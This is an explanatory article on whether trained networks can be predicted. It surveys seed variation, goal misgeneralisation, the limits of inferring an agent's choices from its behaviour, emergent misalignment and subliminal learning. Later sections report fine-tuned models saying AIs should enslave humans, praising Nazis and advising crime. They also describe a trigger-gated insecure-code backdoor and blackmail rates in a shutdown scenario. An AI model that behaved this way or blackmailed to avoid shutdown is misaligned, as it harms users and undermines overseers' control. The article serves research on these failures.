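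The researchers then tried 1,000 strings such as `)(`, which have equal numbers of each bracket but are not properly nested. Some networks accepted nearly all of them and others rejected most. Networks with one layer never learned the nesting rule, while those with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending on the settings and the seed. Weight decay, a setting that keeps the weights small during training, made counting more common in networks with one or three layers but made nesting more common in networks with two. This result suggests that if networks learn the simplest rule that fits, as people often say, which rule is simplest depends on details of the network.

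A few of the one-layer networks accepted an unfamiliar string if its first bracket was an opening one, a rule the researchers had not designed the data to allow. The rule gives the wrong answer for half of the incorrect strings in training, so the networks cannot have been using it on familiar strings. Li and colleagues suspect that it was left over from an early stage of training and that later training suppressed it only for familiar strings.

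### What does fix the function

The training data alone do not determine which function a network learns. The final weights also depend on the program code, the random seed, the order of the examples and the hardware. If the data and all of these factors are the same, and the arithmetic is repeatable in the sense described earlier, training will produce the same network again.

The developer still does not know beforehand which network training will produce, and normally has to run the training to find out. There is little reason to expect an easy shortcut, because Summers and Dinneen found that training is highly sensitive to the initial weights. Even after training, the developer has only a list of weights, and usually has to test the network on unfamiliar inputs to learn how it treats them.

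Li and colleagues found a partial way around testing networks on unfamiliar strings. In some of their networks, the part that relates tokens to each other tracked whether the brackets were nested. These networks usually applied the nesting rule to unfamiliar strings, so the researchers could forecast their behaviour by watching them process only familiar ones. The researchers also found that some of the parts that tracked nesting worked against the nesting rule, so these parts were good evidence of what the network would do without being the cause. The method still requires a trained network, and the researchers had to know which two rules to look for.

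### Training again with another seed

Researchers can train several networks on the same data with different random seeds to measure how much of the networks' behaviour the data leave undetermined. In the best-known study of this kind, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on new examples from the training distribution. Such models may behave very differently on inputs from outside that distribution.

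Their simplest illustration is a standard model of an epidemic. It has two unknowns, the rate β at which an infected person infects others and the number of days D for which a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case numbers determine only this difference. A growth rate of 0.3 per day fits both β = 1.3 with D = 1 and β = 0.35 with D = 20. The early curves are the same, but at the peak about 3 per cent of the population is infected at once in the first case and about 58 per cent in the second. A program that fits the model to early data may return either pair, or another with the same growth rate, depending on where it starts its search.

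D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, with different random seeds. On ordinary test photographs the copies averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its score on pixelated ones.

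The spread was smaller on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual positions and settings, where the standard deviation in accuracy was only 0.2 points. Yet two copies gave different labels to 51 per cent of the ObjectNet pictures on average, and to 16 per cent of the ordinary ones. Someone who had tested one copy could forecast another's accuracy on ObjectNet very closely, but would often be wrong about its label for a particular picture.

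Language models can vary even more. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence implies another. (Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples.) The copies differed only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of a small final layer. All of them scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on new examples from the training distribution. But some pairs swapped the subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent, and guessing would give 50.

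A model that assumes one sentence follows from another whenever it reuses the same words will get every such pair wrong, although this shortcut often works in the training data. Some copies apparently relied on it much more than others. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), a later study of the same 100 copies found that those that relied on the shortcut and those that used grammar had ended up in separate regions of the space of possible weights. The copies were much more consistent on most other kinds of sentence, with reasonably steady results in five of McCoy and colleagues' six main test categories.

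Some variation between seeds comes from chance in the choice of test questions rather than from real differences between models. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on another language task. The standard deviation of the smaller model's test error was 0.80 points, but it would be an estimated 0.21 with an unlimited supply of test questions. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of its variation was real. This chance variation is also far too small to explain a range from 0 to 66 per cent.

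### Evidence that seeds matter less

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a large collection of more realistic tests, gave a different result. It contains ten datasets in which the test data differ from the training data as they might in actual use. In one, a network learns to recognise tumours in tissue slides from some hospitals and is tested on slides from another. Leaving out two datasets that measure performance on small subgroups, *WILDS* reports an average standard deviation between runs of 2.6 per cent out of distribution and 2.0 per cent in distribution, which it treats as comparable. The figures it lists for the other eight datasets are even closer, averaging about 2.2 and 2.1 per cent.

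Koh and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Their training data came from several sources, such as different hospitals or cameras, and they chose between versions of each model by testing them on data from a source not used in training. Both steps help exclude functions that work for only one source.

But runs can agree without having learned the right function. Performance fell on all ten datasets, and accuracy on the tumour slides dropped from 93.2 to 70.3 per cent. The runs were usually wrong to a similar extent. The lower accuracy is bad for patients, but the similarity between runs makes forecasting easier, since a developer who had tested one model at a new hospital would have a fair idea of how the next one would do there.

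### Recent seed studies

The models in these experiments are old and small by current standards, but newer ones can also vary a great deal. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned a speech-recognition model with two billion weights on 460 hours of audiobook recordings, using six seeds. On new audiobook recordings, the share of words the models got wrong varied by only 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a more varied collection of recordings, it varied by 8.57 points, and the model that did best on the audiobooks did worst.

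All six runs began from the same weights, so the seed affected only dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and the order of the recordings. Turning dropout off left most of the variation in place. Training on 960 hours of more varied recordings reduced the seed's influence but did not remove it, and making three passes through the same 460 hours did not reduce it at all.

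Other recent work found less variation. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared three seeds on 3,264 combinations of a grammatical rule and a training set-up. The median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and gaps were generally larger for rules the models had not learned well. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models with 14 to 410 million weights. Late in training, the larger models' predictions became more alike across seeds, while the smallest models' did not. For rare words, however, predictions ended up less alike than before training, when every model gave all tokens nearly equal probabilities.

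These results suggest that models agree most on what their training data cover well, and that larger models agree more. Today's leading models could therefore depend less on the seed than BERT did. This is a guess, because the largest model in the study by Fehlauer and colleagues has only about a thousandth as many weights as Llama 3.1 405B. Testing it would mean training a leading model many times, which would be extremely expensive.

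A developer might train a model with several random seeds, test each version and keep the best one. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) tried this with image classifiers, measuring how often it could prove that small changes to a picture would not alter the label. With handwritten digits, the seeds that did best on one test set also did best on a second, with correlations of at least 96.6 per cent. With images of frost on Mars, the correlation was as low as 31.1 per cent, so a seed's good result on one test set was sometimes a poor predictor of its result on the next.

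Premise 4 is therefore false as it stands, but a weaker version is often true. Someone who knows the data and has seen a few networks trained on them can usually forecast how accurate the next one will be on similar inputs. For unfamiliar inputs, how accurate the forecast is depends on whether the learning method produces networks that generalise in the same way every time, and the only way to find out is to test several of them.

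### Two goals that coincided in training

The same ambiguity can affect what a system appears to be trying to do. Langosco and colleagues showed this with CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to avoid obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. They trained a network to play it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to increase a reward, and rewarded it only for getting the coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go to the right" earned the same reward.

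When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the network still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. The reward was correct, but both goals led to the same behaviour in the training levels.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment, and their network got the coin in 59.1 per cent of the altered levels. A character that merely moved right, with random jumps, got it in 55.5 per cent, because the coin was often in its path. The score alone could have been mistaken for partial success, but recordings showed the trained network jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

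"Reach the wall" fitted the training levels as well as "go to the right" did, because the coin had always been next to a wall. To test which the network had learned, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. The network went straight through it in all 114 cases, which suggests that it had learned to move right. But the network's critic, the component that estimated how much reward to expect, gave its highest estimate at the wall. So two parts of the same system had generalised differently from the same levels.

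Unlike the BERT copies, the CoinRun networks behaved consistently across seeds, so anyone who had seen one run past the coin could have predicted that the next would too. Researchers can sometimes predict such errors in more detail. *Mechanisms of Misgeneralization in Physical Sequence Modeling* (2026) predicted how trained models would depart from the intended distribution of a physical quantity, with about equal accuracy for three seeds.

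### Data that separate the possibilities

Developers can often remove the ambiguity once they know about it. Placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the network's behaviour in the altered game. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each level was enough for a network to find it anywhere. But no fixed amount of variation always works. In a similar maze game, where the reward was cheese in the top right corner, the network still relied on the location until the cheese had appeared across quite a large area.

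Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that training may accept a network that pursues the wrong goal, even when a few training levels distinguish that goal from the intended one. Suppose the total reward in each level lies between 0 and 1, and the two goals call for different behaviour in a fraction α of the training levels. A network that always pursues the wrong goal loses at most 1 in each of those levels and nothing in the rest, so its average reward is at most α below the best possible. If training stops once the average is within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, it may accept this network. For example, if the coin is out of place in one level in a thousand and training stops within 0.01 of the best score, a network that ignores the coin can score well enough to be accepted. The theorem shows only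 that training can accept such a network, and whether it does depends on the inductive bias.

The researchers propose repeatedly choosing the training levels in which the network falls furthest short of the best possible reward. A network that ignores the coin will then face more and more levels with the coin out of place. They proved that if this procedure gets close enough to its optimum, the network will do nearly as well as possible on any mixture of the available levels. In their experiments, existing methods of this kind reduced goal misgeneralisation but did not always prevent it. The guarantee also requires that developers can generate the levels that matter and reward the right behaviour in them.

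For some tasks, developers may be unable to get examples that distinguish between two behaviours that both fit the training data. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers a model trained on labels that are always correct. The model could learn to give the correct answer or the answer a human engineer would give, because the two are the same throughout training. To separate them, the developers would need examples where the engineer is wrong but the label is right. A specialist could provide some by checking the engineer's work, but not for questions that no person can answer reliably.

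## What past behaviour lets an observer rule out

People usually predict each other without knowing anything about each other's brain cells or upbringing. They assume that a person has certain desires and beliefs, then work out what such a person would do. According to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, this also works for many other systems. A bear hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce, and this description helps people guess what bears will do as the climate warms. An observer who cannot predict a trained system from its weights or training data could watch it act, infer its beliefs and goals, and use them to forecast its decisions in new situations.

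In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) of Google DeepMind use the bear to introduce a calculation of how much such an observer can learn. They assume the observer has unlimited records of a system's decisions and their results, and ask which decisions those records rule out in a new setting.

### Causal models and interventions

A causal model lists variables and gives each one a rule that sets its value from other variables and hidden factors. For example, air pressure affects both the needle of a barometer and the chance of rain. An intervention sets a variable directly, replacing its rule. Pushing the needle to "low" does not bring on rain, because the needle no longer depends on the pressure. A model in which the needle caused the rain could fit every past record of needles and rain equally well, but it would be wrong about the effect of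 pushing the needle. Records made without interventions therefore cannot always show what an intervention will do.

Bellot and colleagues make three main assumptions about the system. It acts as if it consulted a causal model of its surroundings, its "world model", whatever happens inside it. It is "grounded", meaning that its world model gives the correct probability of every outcome of every decision in the observed setting. It always chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model, where utility is a score between 0 and 1 that the observer can also see. These assumptions make the observer's task easier than it would be in practice, since real systems make mistakes and may pursue something other than the visible score.

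An observer can rule out a decision in a new setting if some other decision beats it in every world model that fits the records. The system is weakly predictable in that setting if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. When there are only two decisions, the two conditions are the same.

### The medical example

Suppose an AI system chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, so that as many patients as possible recover. Hidden factors such as fitness put each patient into one of five equally likely cases. Z is the patient's blood pressure, which has two levels, and a result of 1 means the patient recovers.

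| Case | Z | Result of treatment 0 | Result of treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Treatment 1 works in three cases and treatment 0 in two, so a grounded system that knows nothing else about a patient will choose treatment 1. The observer can predict this from the records.

Now suppose the hospital uses the system for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes Z at 1 for everyone. Nothing changes in cases 1 and 4, where Z was 1 already. But nobody has seen what the treatments do in cases 2, 3 and 5 when Z is 1, so the system's world model could contain anything there. These three models all match the table above and differ only in what they predict once the second drug has fixed Z:

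| World model | Treatment 0 works in cases | Treatment 1 works in cases | Recovery rate under 1 minus rate under 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 |
| B | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 4 | 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 |
| C | 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8 |

A system with model A or C would choose treatment 1, and a system with model B would choose treatment 0. Bellot and colleagues use models A and B to show that an observer cannot tell from the records which treatment the system would choose. Of the models consistent with the records, model C is the most favourable to treatment 1.

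The last column is the preference gap, which is how much better the system predicts one decision will do than another. The gap for treatment 1 is lowest if treatment 1 fails in all three unseen cases and treatment 0 works in all of them. Treatment 1 then has a recovery rate of 0.4 and treatment 0 has 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so the gap is −0.4, as in model B. The gap for treatment 0 is lowest if treatment 0 fails in all three unseen cases and treatment 1 works in all of them. It is then 0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8, as in model C.

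The observer could rule out a treatment only if the other one did better even in its worst case. The lower bounds on both gaps are negative, so the observer can rule out neither treatment. The records do contain some information, because without them either gap could have been as low as −1.

### When the observer can rule something out

Theorem 1 in the paper generalises this calculation. An observer can rule out a decision d\* if and only if some other decision d does better even when every unseen case goes as badly as possible for d and as well as possible for d\*. Let p be the share of past cases in which Z already had its new value, and let a and b be the average utilities of d and d\* in those cases. If the system has no other information about the case, and its decision does not affect Z, the condition is

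p × a − (p × b + 1 − p) > 0, or equivalently a − b > (1 − p)/p

The term 1 − p is the share of unseen cases, all of which count in favour of d\*. In the medical example, p is 0.4, a is 1 (treatment 1 works in both cases with Z = 1) and b is 0.5, so a − b is 0.5, far below the required 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. With the same recovery rates, the observer could rule out treatment 0 if Z had been 1 for more than two thirds of past patients. Utility lies between 0 and 1, so a − b cannot exceed 1, and the observer can rule something out only if the new condition held in more than half of past cases.

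The full theorem also covers systems that know something about the case, such as a patient's age. If c is that information, the condition becomes

E_d × q_d / (q_d + u_d) > (E_d\* × q_d\* + u_d\*) / (q_d\* + u_d\*)

Here q_d is the share of past cases under d that fitted c and already had the new value of Z, u_d is the share in which Z had a different value, and E_d is the average utility of d in the cases included in q_d. The left side is the lowest utility d could have in the new setting, and the right side is the highest d\* could have. The denominators are there because fixing Z may change which patients fit the description c.

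This makes forecasts about particular kinds of case harder. Suppose Z was 1 for 80 per cent of past patients, and a tenth of the patients with Z = 1 were over 70. For patients in general, treatment 1 would need an advantage of more than 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 before the observer could rule anything out. For the over-70s, the weight that replaces p is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.2), or about 0.29. Because this is less than half, the observer can rule out nothing, however large the advantage was.

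### More settings and weaker assumptions

Watching the system in several settings can help an observer rule out more. Suppose a new setting fixes two conditions, each of which held independently in 80 per cent of past cases. Both held together in 64 per cent, so the required advantage is 0.36/0.64, or about 0.56. If the observer has also watched the system in a setting that fixed one of the conditions, only the other is uncertain, and the required advantage falls to 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. Bellot and colleagues prove that observing extra settings never makes the bounds worse.

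The observer also needs to know what will change. If the system learns only that the rule behind some variable will be different, without learning how, its past behaviour rules out nothing at all. The paper gives lower bounds for the medical example under several other assumptions:

| Assumption | Lowest gap for treatment 1 | Lowest gap for treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| All the original assumptions | −0.4 | −0.8 |
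| The system's probabilities may be slightly wrong (a total variation distance of up to 0.1) | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The system pursues a proxy that is met in at least 90 per cent of recoveries | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Z is 1 for 90 per cent of new patients, for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |
| The change is completely unknown | −1 | −1 |

The proxy in the third row raises the same problem as the CoinRun network, which seemed to pursue the coin but had learned to go right. If the observer knows nothing about how the proxy relates to the visible score, both bounds fall to −1. If a system ignores small differences in utility, d has to beat d\* by more than the smallest difference the system acts on.

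Knowledge about causes, by contrast, can let the observer rule out more. If the observer and the system both knew that no hidden factor affected both blood pressure and recovery, the recovery rates of 1 and 0.5 among past patients with Z = 1 would apply to everyone else too. Those rates would then hold in the new setting, and the observer could rule out treatment 0. Bellot and colleagues show that even a weaker version of this knowledge tightens the bounds.

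### Fairness and harm

An observer might also want to know whether a system expects its decisions to be unfair or harmful. On one common definition, a decision is fair to someone if the result would have been the same had they belonged to a different group, such as another sex. Suppose members of one group do well 70 per cent of the time after a certain decision. The system may believe that belonging to the other group would have changed this rate by anything from −70 to +30 percentage points. Whatever the success rate, this range includes zero and is 100 points wide, so the observer can never conclude that the system considers its decision unfair, or that it considers it even roughly fair.

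An observer can learn more from behaviour about harm, which the paper defines as leaving someone worse off than a baseline decision would have. If the baseline works for 90 per cent of people and the chosen decision for 30 per cent, a grounded system must expect the decision to harm at least 60 per cent. In the original medical example, treatment 0 works for 40 per cent of patients and treatment 1 for 60 per cent. These two rates show only that treatment 1 harms between 0 and 40 per cent of patients. The table of cases puts the share at 20 per cent, all in case 3, but the observer never sees the same patient under both treatments.

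### How far the limits apply

An observer who can change the system's surroundings at will, rather than only watch, can learn much more than these limits allow. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, presents a theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents that respond optimally to every local intervention. In almost all environments that meet certain technical conditions, an observer can work out from these responses the exact causal structure and probabilities behind everything that affects the agent's utility. But the observer must first see how the agent responds to every such intervention, so few of the settings that matter are still new.

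Related results support the assumption that capable systems have world models. Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025), in *General agents need world models*, proved that any agent that can generalise across goals that take many steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that an observer can extract this model from the agent's behaviour. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment.

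Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object that no imperfect agent performs well on every goal, and show how to extract its model piece by piece. Suppose an observer wants to know the probability an agent assigns to a door opening when pushed. The observer offers it two goals, that the door opens exactly r times in nine pushes or exactly r + 1 times, and raises r until the agent prefers the lower number. An agent that puts the probability at 0.73 switches at r = 7, which gives an estimate of (7 + 0.5)/10 = 0.75. For an agent that chooses perfectly, the error is at most 0.05, and this bound shrinks with more pushes. But where the agent performs badly, its behaviour does not reveal an accurate model of the world.

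If an observer cannot assume that an agent chooses well, even the agent's goals become uncertain. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that any behaviour is compatible with any goal, given a suitable theory of how the agent plans. A chess player who wins every game may want to win and play well, or may want to lose and always choose the worst move for that purpose. The second description is about as simple as the first, so a preference for simple explanations does not exclude it. Both predict the same moves, but if something corrects the player's planning, the first predicts that the player will win and the second that the player will lose.

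Language models depart from the ideal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, found that most of the leading models they tested did not fully use their abilities to pursue the goal they had been given. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, navigate grids to a goal square. Some grids contained a key that opened nothing. About 97 per cent of the model's moves were still optimal, so an observer who assumed that it was pursuing only the goal square would have predicted it well. But the model picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its non-optimal moves were towards the key.

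Arghal and colleagues also used the model's internal numbers to decode roughly where it represented itself and the goal, and which moves it planned. Its actions broadly matched what they decoded. Bellot and colleagues' limits do not apply to an observer with this kind of access. In the medical example, the observer would only need to find out what the system predicts in cases 2, 3 and 5, although interpretability methods cannot yet do this reliably for large models. The observer could also ask the system, but the researchers point out that its answers may not match its behaviour.

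The bounds also allow for every world model that fits the records, however strange. An observer with good reason to think some models are more likely than others could give a probability instead, just as people expect the next emerald to be green rather than grue.

Even without such reasons, a partial prediction may be enough. Suppose Z was 1 for 80 per cent of past patients, and three treatments worked for 60, 50 and 10 per cent of them. The required advantage is 0.25, so the observer can rule out the third treatment but cannot tell which of the other two the system will choose. If the third is the dangerous one, that is what the hospital most needed to know. But the method rules out only decisions to which the system assigns a low expected score. If a treatment scores well because the score leaves out its side effects, the observer may be unable to rule it out, even if it is very dangerous.

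## Narrow training that changed behaviour elsewhere

Researchers who fine-tune a model know much more about it than the observer in the previous section, who had only a system's past behaviour to go on. They can test the model beforehand, and they choose every example in the new training data. Even so, several have found that a short round of fine-tuning changed the model's behaviour on inputs unrelated to those examples.

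### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In February 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a beginner asked for a simple Python program and received code with a security flaw that the answer never mentioned. In his talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans (2025) describes how the model then responded to neutral questions unrelated to code. When asked for three thoughts about humans and AIs, it sometimes answered that AIs are superior and should enslave humans. In other answers it praised the Nazis or gave dangerous advice. Most answers were still normal, but about 20 per cent of those to the eight questions the researchers featured were misaligned, meaning malicious or hostile to people.

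The researchers trained three other models for comparison, and all three gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight questions. The first learned from secure code, and the second from insecure code that the user had asked for, with a reason such as teaching. The effect therefore depended on the code being both insecure and unrequested. The third learned to accept harmful requests, as if its safety training had been broken. The model trained on secretly insecure code mostly refused such requests, so the effect differed from a general loss of safety training.

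Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions on each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Fine-tuning on either kind of wrong answer made the model broadly misaligned, whatever the subject, but fine-tuning on the correct answers did not. For example, after training on wrong answers about car maintenance, the model suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

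Those wrong answers came from a model told to be wrong, so the fine-tuned model might have picked up hidden traces of malice in their wording. Wang and colleagues tested this by training a reasoning model, o3-mini, with reinforcement learning instead. The model wrote its own answers and received only a score, which was higher for wrong answers. It too became misaligned on unrelated questions.

### Why the broad change is easier to learn

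Evans's explanation is that a malicious assistant is much more likely than a well-meaning one to hide a security flaw in a beginner's program. Making the model more malicious therefore raises the probability of the code in the examples, so each training step makes it slightly more malicious.

A simplified calculation shows how strong this pressure could be. Suppose 99.9 per cent of a model's answers come from a helpful character, which hides a flaw in 1 per cent of its programs, and 0.1 per cent come from a malicious character, which hides one in 50 per cent. Each flawed program multiplies the odds of the malicious character by 50, so its probability rises to about 5 per cent after one program, 71 per cent after two and 99 per cent after three. If the user asks for insecure code to use in a class, both characters will write it, so the odds stay the same. This fits the behaviour of the comparison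 model that learned from requested flaws. Real training adjusts weights and does not calculate odds, but it pushes in the same direction.

This does not explain why the malice spreads beyond code. A model that was malicious only when writing code would fit the examples equally well, just as "get the coin" and "go to the right" fitted the same game levels. Evans points out that no example shows the model behaving well on another subject, so nothing in the data counters the spread. Examples of good behaviour can limit it. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a certain trigger, and its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned only when the trigger was present.

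The inductive bias also seems to favour the broad change. Soligo and colleagues compared a generally misaligned model with one that misbehaved only in the trained subject. Hao and Andrews (2026) report in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* that the general version consistently reached a lower loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that it was also more efficient and more stable. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues then looked for a narrow solution by fine-tuning a model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice, varying how the size of the training steps changed over time. None of their runs learned the advice equally well while staying much better behaved elsewhere. A narrow solution may still exist, but ordinary training did not find one in these runs.

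Wang and colleagues looked for the malicious character inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal numbers down into components called features, many of which people can interpret. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the thousand or so that had become most active after fine-tuning on wrong answers, and tested the effect of strengthening or weakening each one. The feature with the strongest effect, which they named the "toxic persona", is normally active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. They suggest that GPT-4o had learned such characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on wrong answers made it behave like them.

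Giordani (2025) argues instead, in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, that narrow fine-tuning erodes the model's safety training. Erosion may contribute, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because Evans and colleagues found the effect in base models, which have had no safety training, and Wang and colleagues found it just as strongly in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests.

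### How widely the result holds

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) again found that GPT-4o became misaligned after training on insecure code, but the same happened consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, which had 235 and 671 billion weights. Three more became misaligned with one of two random seeds. Someone who had read only the first paper might have wrongly predicted that any large model would become misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of each model during training. On average, the last copy that showed no misalignment had already learned 93 per cent of the coding task, so stopping early would usually have avoided the problem while keeping most of the coding skill.

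Evans, by contrast, reports a difference between the secure and insecure models very early in training. The two findings may be compatible because they rest on different measurements. Evans and colleagues measured the probability the model gave to misaligned answers, while Schreiber and Goldstein looked for a statistically significant change in the text it wrote. A small early rise in probability could fail to show up in a few hundred samples.

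In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out questions on the training data's subject. Their score is the rise in bad behaviour divided by the largest possible rise, so a model that went from 20 to 60 per cent would score 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, and models trained on good answers to the same prompts scored close to zero. Ministral also became less capable, which may account for part of its score. The researchers suspect that Qwen3.8-27B barely changed because their fine-tuning method reached only part of its unusual design.

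Schreiber and Goldstein had found that larger models were more susceptible. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size, but the largest model they tested, with 70 billion weights, was much smaller than the two that Schreiber and Goldstein found to be consistently affected.

Even if we correctly predict how often a model will misbehave, we may not be able to predict in what ways. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models that gave the same share of misaligned answers to the original eight questions. In 68 per cent of the pairs, the two models' scores differed by more than 0.2 on at least one kind of behaviour, most often deception.

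### Traits passed on through numbers

Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger effect in 2025, which they called subliminal learning. A "teacher" model with some trait writes text unrelated to that trait, and a "student" model trained on the text sometimes acquires it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with two small open models, mainly Qwen2.5-7B. They told the teacher that it loved cats, for example, and asked it to continue sequences such as 378, 232, 489. They kept only answers made up entirely of three-digit numbers and separators, and fine-tuned the student on 10,000 of them. They never gave the student the instruction about cats. They then asked the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

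When the favourite animal was the wolf, the untrained student mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers, and the most affected of the students trained in the standard way mentioned them in 50.4 per cent. The effect was weaker with other animals, and it did not appear with dolphins or in Llama 3.1.

Cloud and colleagues found that the trait did not pass between models with different starting weights. A toy example shows why shared weights could matter. Suppose a student model has two weights, a and b. Its liking for cats is a, and the number it writes is a + b. The teacher has the same weights except that a is larger by 1, so its number is larger by 1. Training the student to match this number raises a and b by a half each, so the student's liking for cats rises by a half, although no example mentioned cats. If another student writes the same number, a + b, but its liking for cats is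 −b, the same training lowers that liking by a half.

Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this for a teacher made by slightly changing the student's starting weights. Let δ be the change and J the table of how much each output depends on each weight. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jδ, and one small training step on the squared difference changes the student's weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJδ. The dot product of this step and δ is a positive multiple of |Jδ|², which is never negative, so the step cannot move the student's weights away from the teacher's, whatever the training text is about. If the student starts from different weights, its J is different and the guarantee no longer holds.

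The proof does not fully explain the experiment with animals. The teacher there had the same weights as the student and differed only in its instructions. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depends on a common fine-tuning method called LoRA, which leaves the original weights W₀ alone and adds a correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here α is a constant that sets the size of the correction, and B and A are two narrow tables of numbers. Their width, r, is called the rank. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a correction of rank 8 has about 66,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million. The wolf preference peaked at rank 32 and had fallen back to 10.3 per cent at rank 512. When the researchers adjusted all the weights directly, subliminal learning disappeared.

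The effect also depended on the system prompt. A student trained under a prompt calling it ChatGPT mentioned wolves in up to 97.9 per cent of its answers when the test used the same prompt, but in less than 1 per cent under the standard prompt calling it Qwen. In students trained under the standard prompt, switching on the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen" produced most of the preference for cats or eagles.

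Nief and colleagues, who could examine only open models, conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA settings and context. Cloud and colleagues found stronger and more consistent effects in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works. Even for the open models, nobody has explained why learning to imitate the numbers changes a model's preference among animals in some runs but not others.

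### Training meant to change behaviour widely

Developers often want narrow training to have broad effects, since they cannot train a model on every situation it will meet. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe how Anthropic tried to stop its models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that the engineer is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity for blackmail. The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of example and measured how often it misbehaved in three such tests:

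| Added training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI behaves well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with better ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of these | 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advises users about their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

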